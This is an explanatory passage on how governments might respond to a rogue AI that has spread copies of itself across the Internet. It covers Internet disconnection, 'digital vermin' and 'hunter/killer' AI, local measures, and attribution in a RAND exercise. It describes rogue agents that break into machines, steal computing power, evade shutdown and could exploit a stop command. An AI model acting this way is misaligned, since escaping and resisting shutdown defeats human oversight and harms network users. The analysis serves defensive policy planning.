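Disconnecting the 10 to 20 biggest Internet exchange points and some important undersea cables could disrupt most traffic. A complete disconnection is not feasible, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points, over 600 active or planned undersea cables, and many private and satellite links. Baran wanted this kind of redundancy, but here it also protects the AI. Even a successful shutdown would only keep the copies from spreading and coordinating. People would still have to find and remove them, without the Internet to help organise the work.

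Vermeer describes two kinds of specialised AI that could be used against a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. He thinks these are more likely to work than the other two responses, partly because governments could give the hunters whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only the computing power it could steal.

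Neither hunters nor vermin exist yet, and people would have to control both, because both would be self-replicating programs. A hunter with strict limits on its behaviour might lose to an opponent without any, but loosening those limits could turn it into a second rogue AI. A stop command built into the vermin would help people clean up afterwards, but the rogue AI might find it and use it first. Welchia, a much simpler self-replicating program, was meant to be helpful but did a lot of damage.

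Vermeer also considers combining the three: using specialised AI first, restricting the Internet to limit further spread, and keeping the pulse as a last resort. He doubts that even this would be enough, and concludes that governments should focus on prevention and on agreeing plans with each other before a crisis.

His pessimism applies to an extreme case. He deliberately left out local measures, such as separating networks or cutting power to a data centre, and measures that depend on long negotiations with other countries. Agents like those in the 2026 experiments, which need GPUs and break into poorly protected machines, would be much more vulnerable to local measures. Using these measures would be more like the operations against botnets than a nuclear attack or a global Internet shutdown.

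Any response also depends on knowing whose agents they are. Attribution emerged as a key need in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, which asked participants to advise the US president after a simulated worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent system had broken in but didn't know which model was behind it until OpenAI came forward. OpenAI could examine records of its own agents, but investigators might have no such records for copies running on stolen machines.
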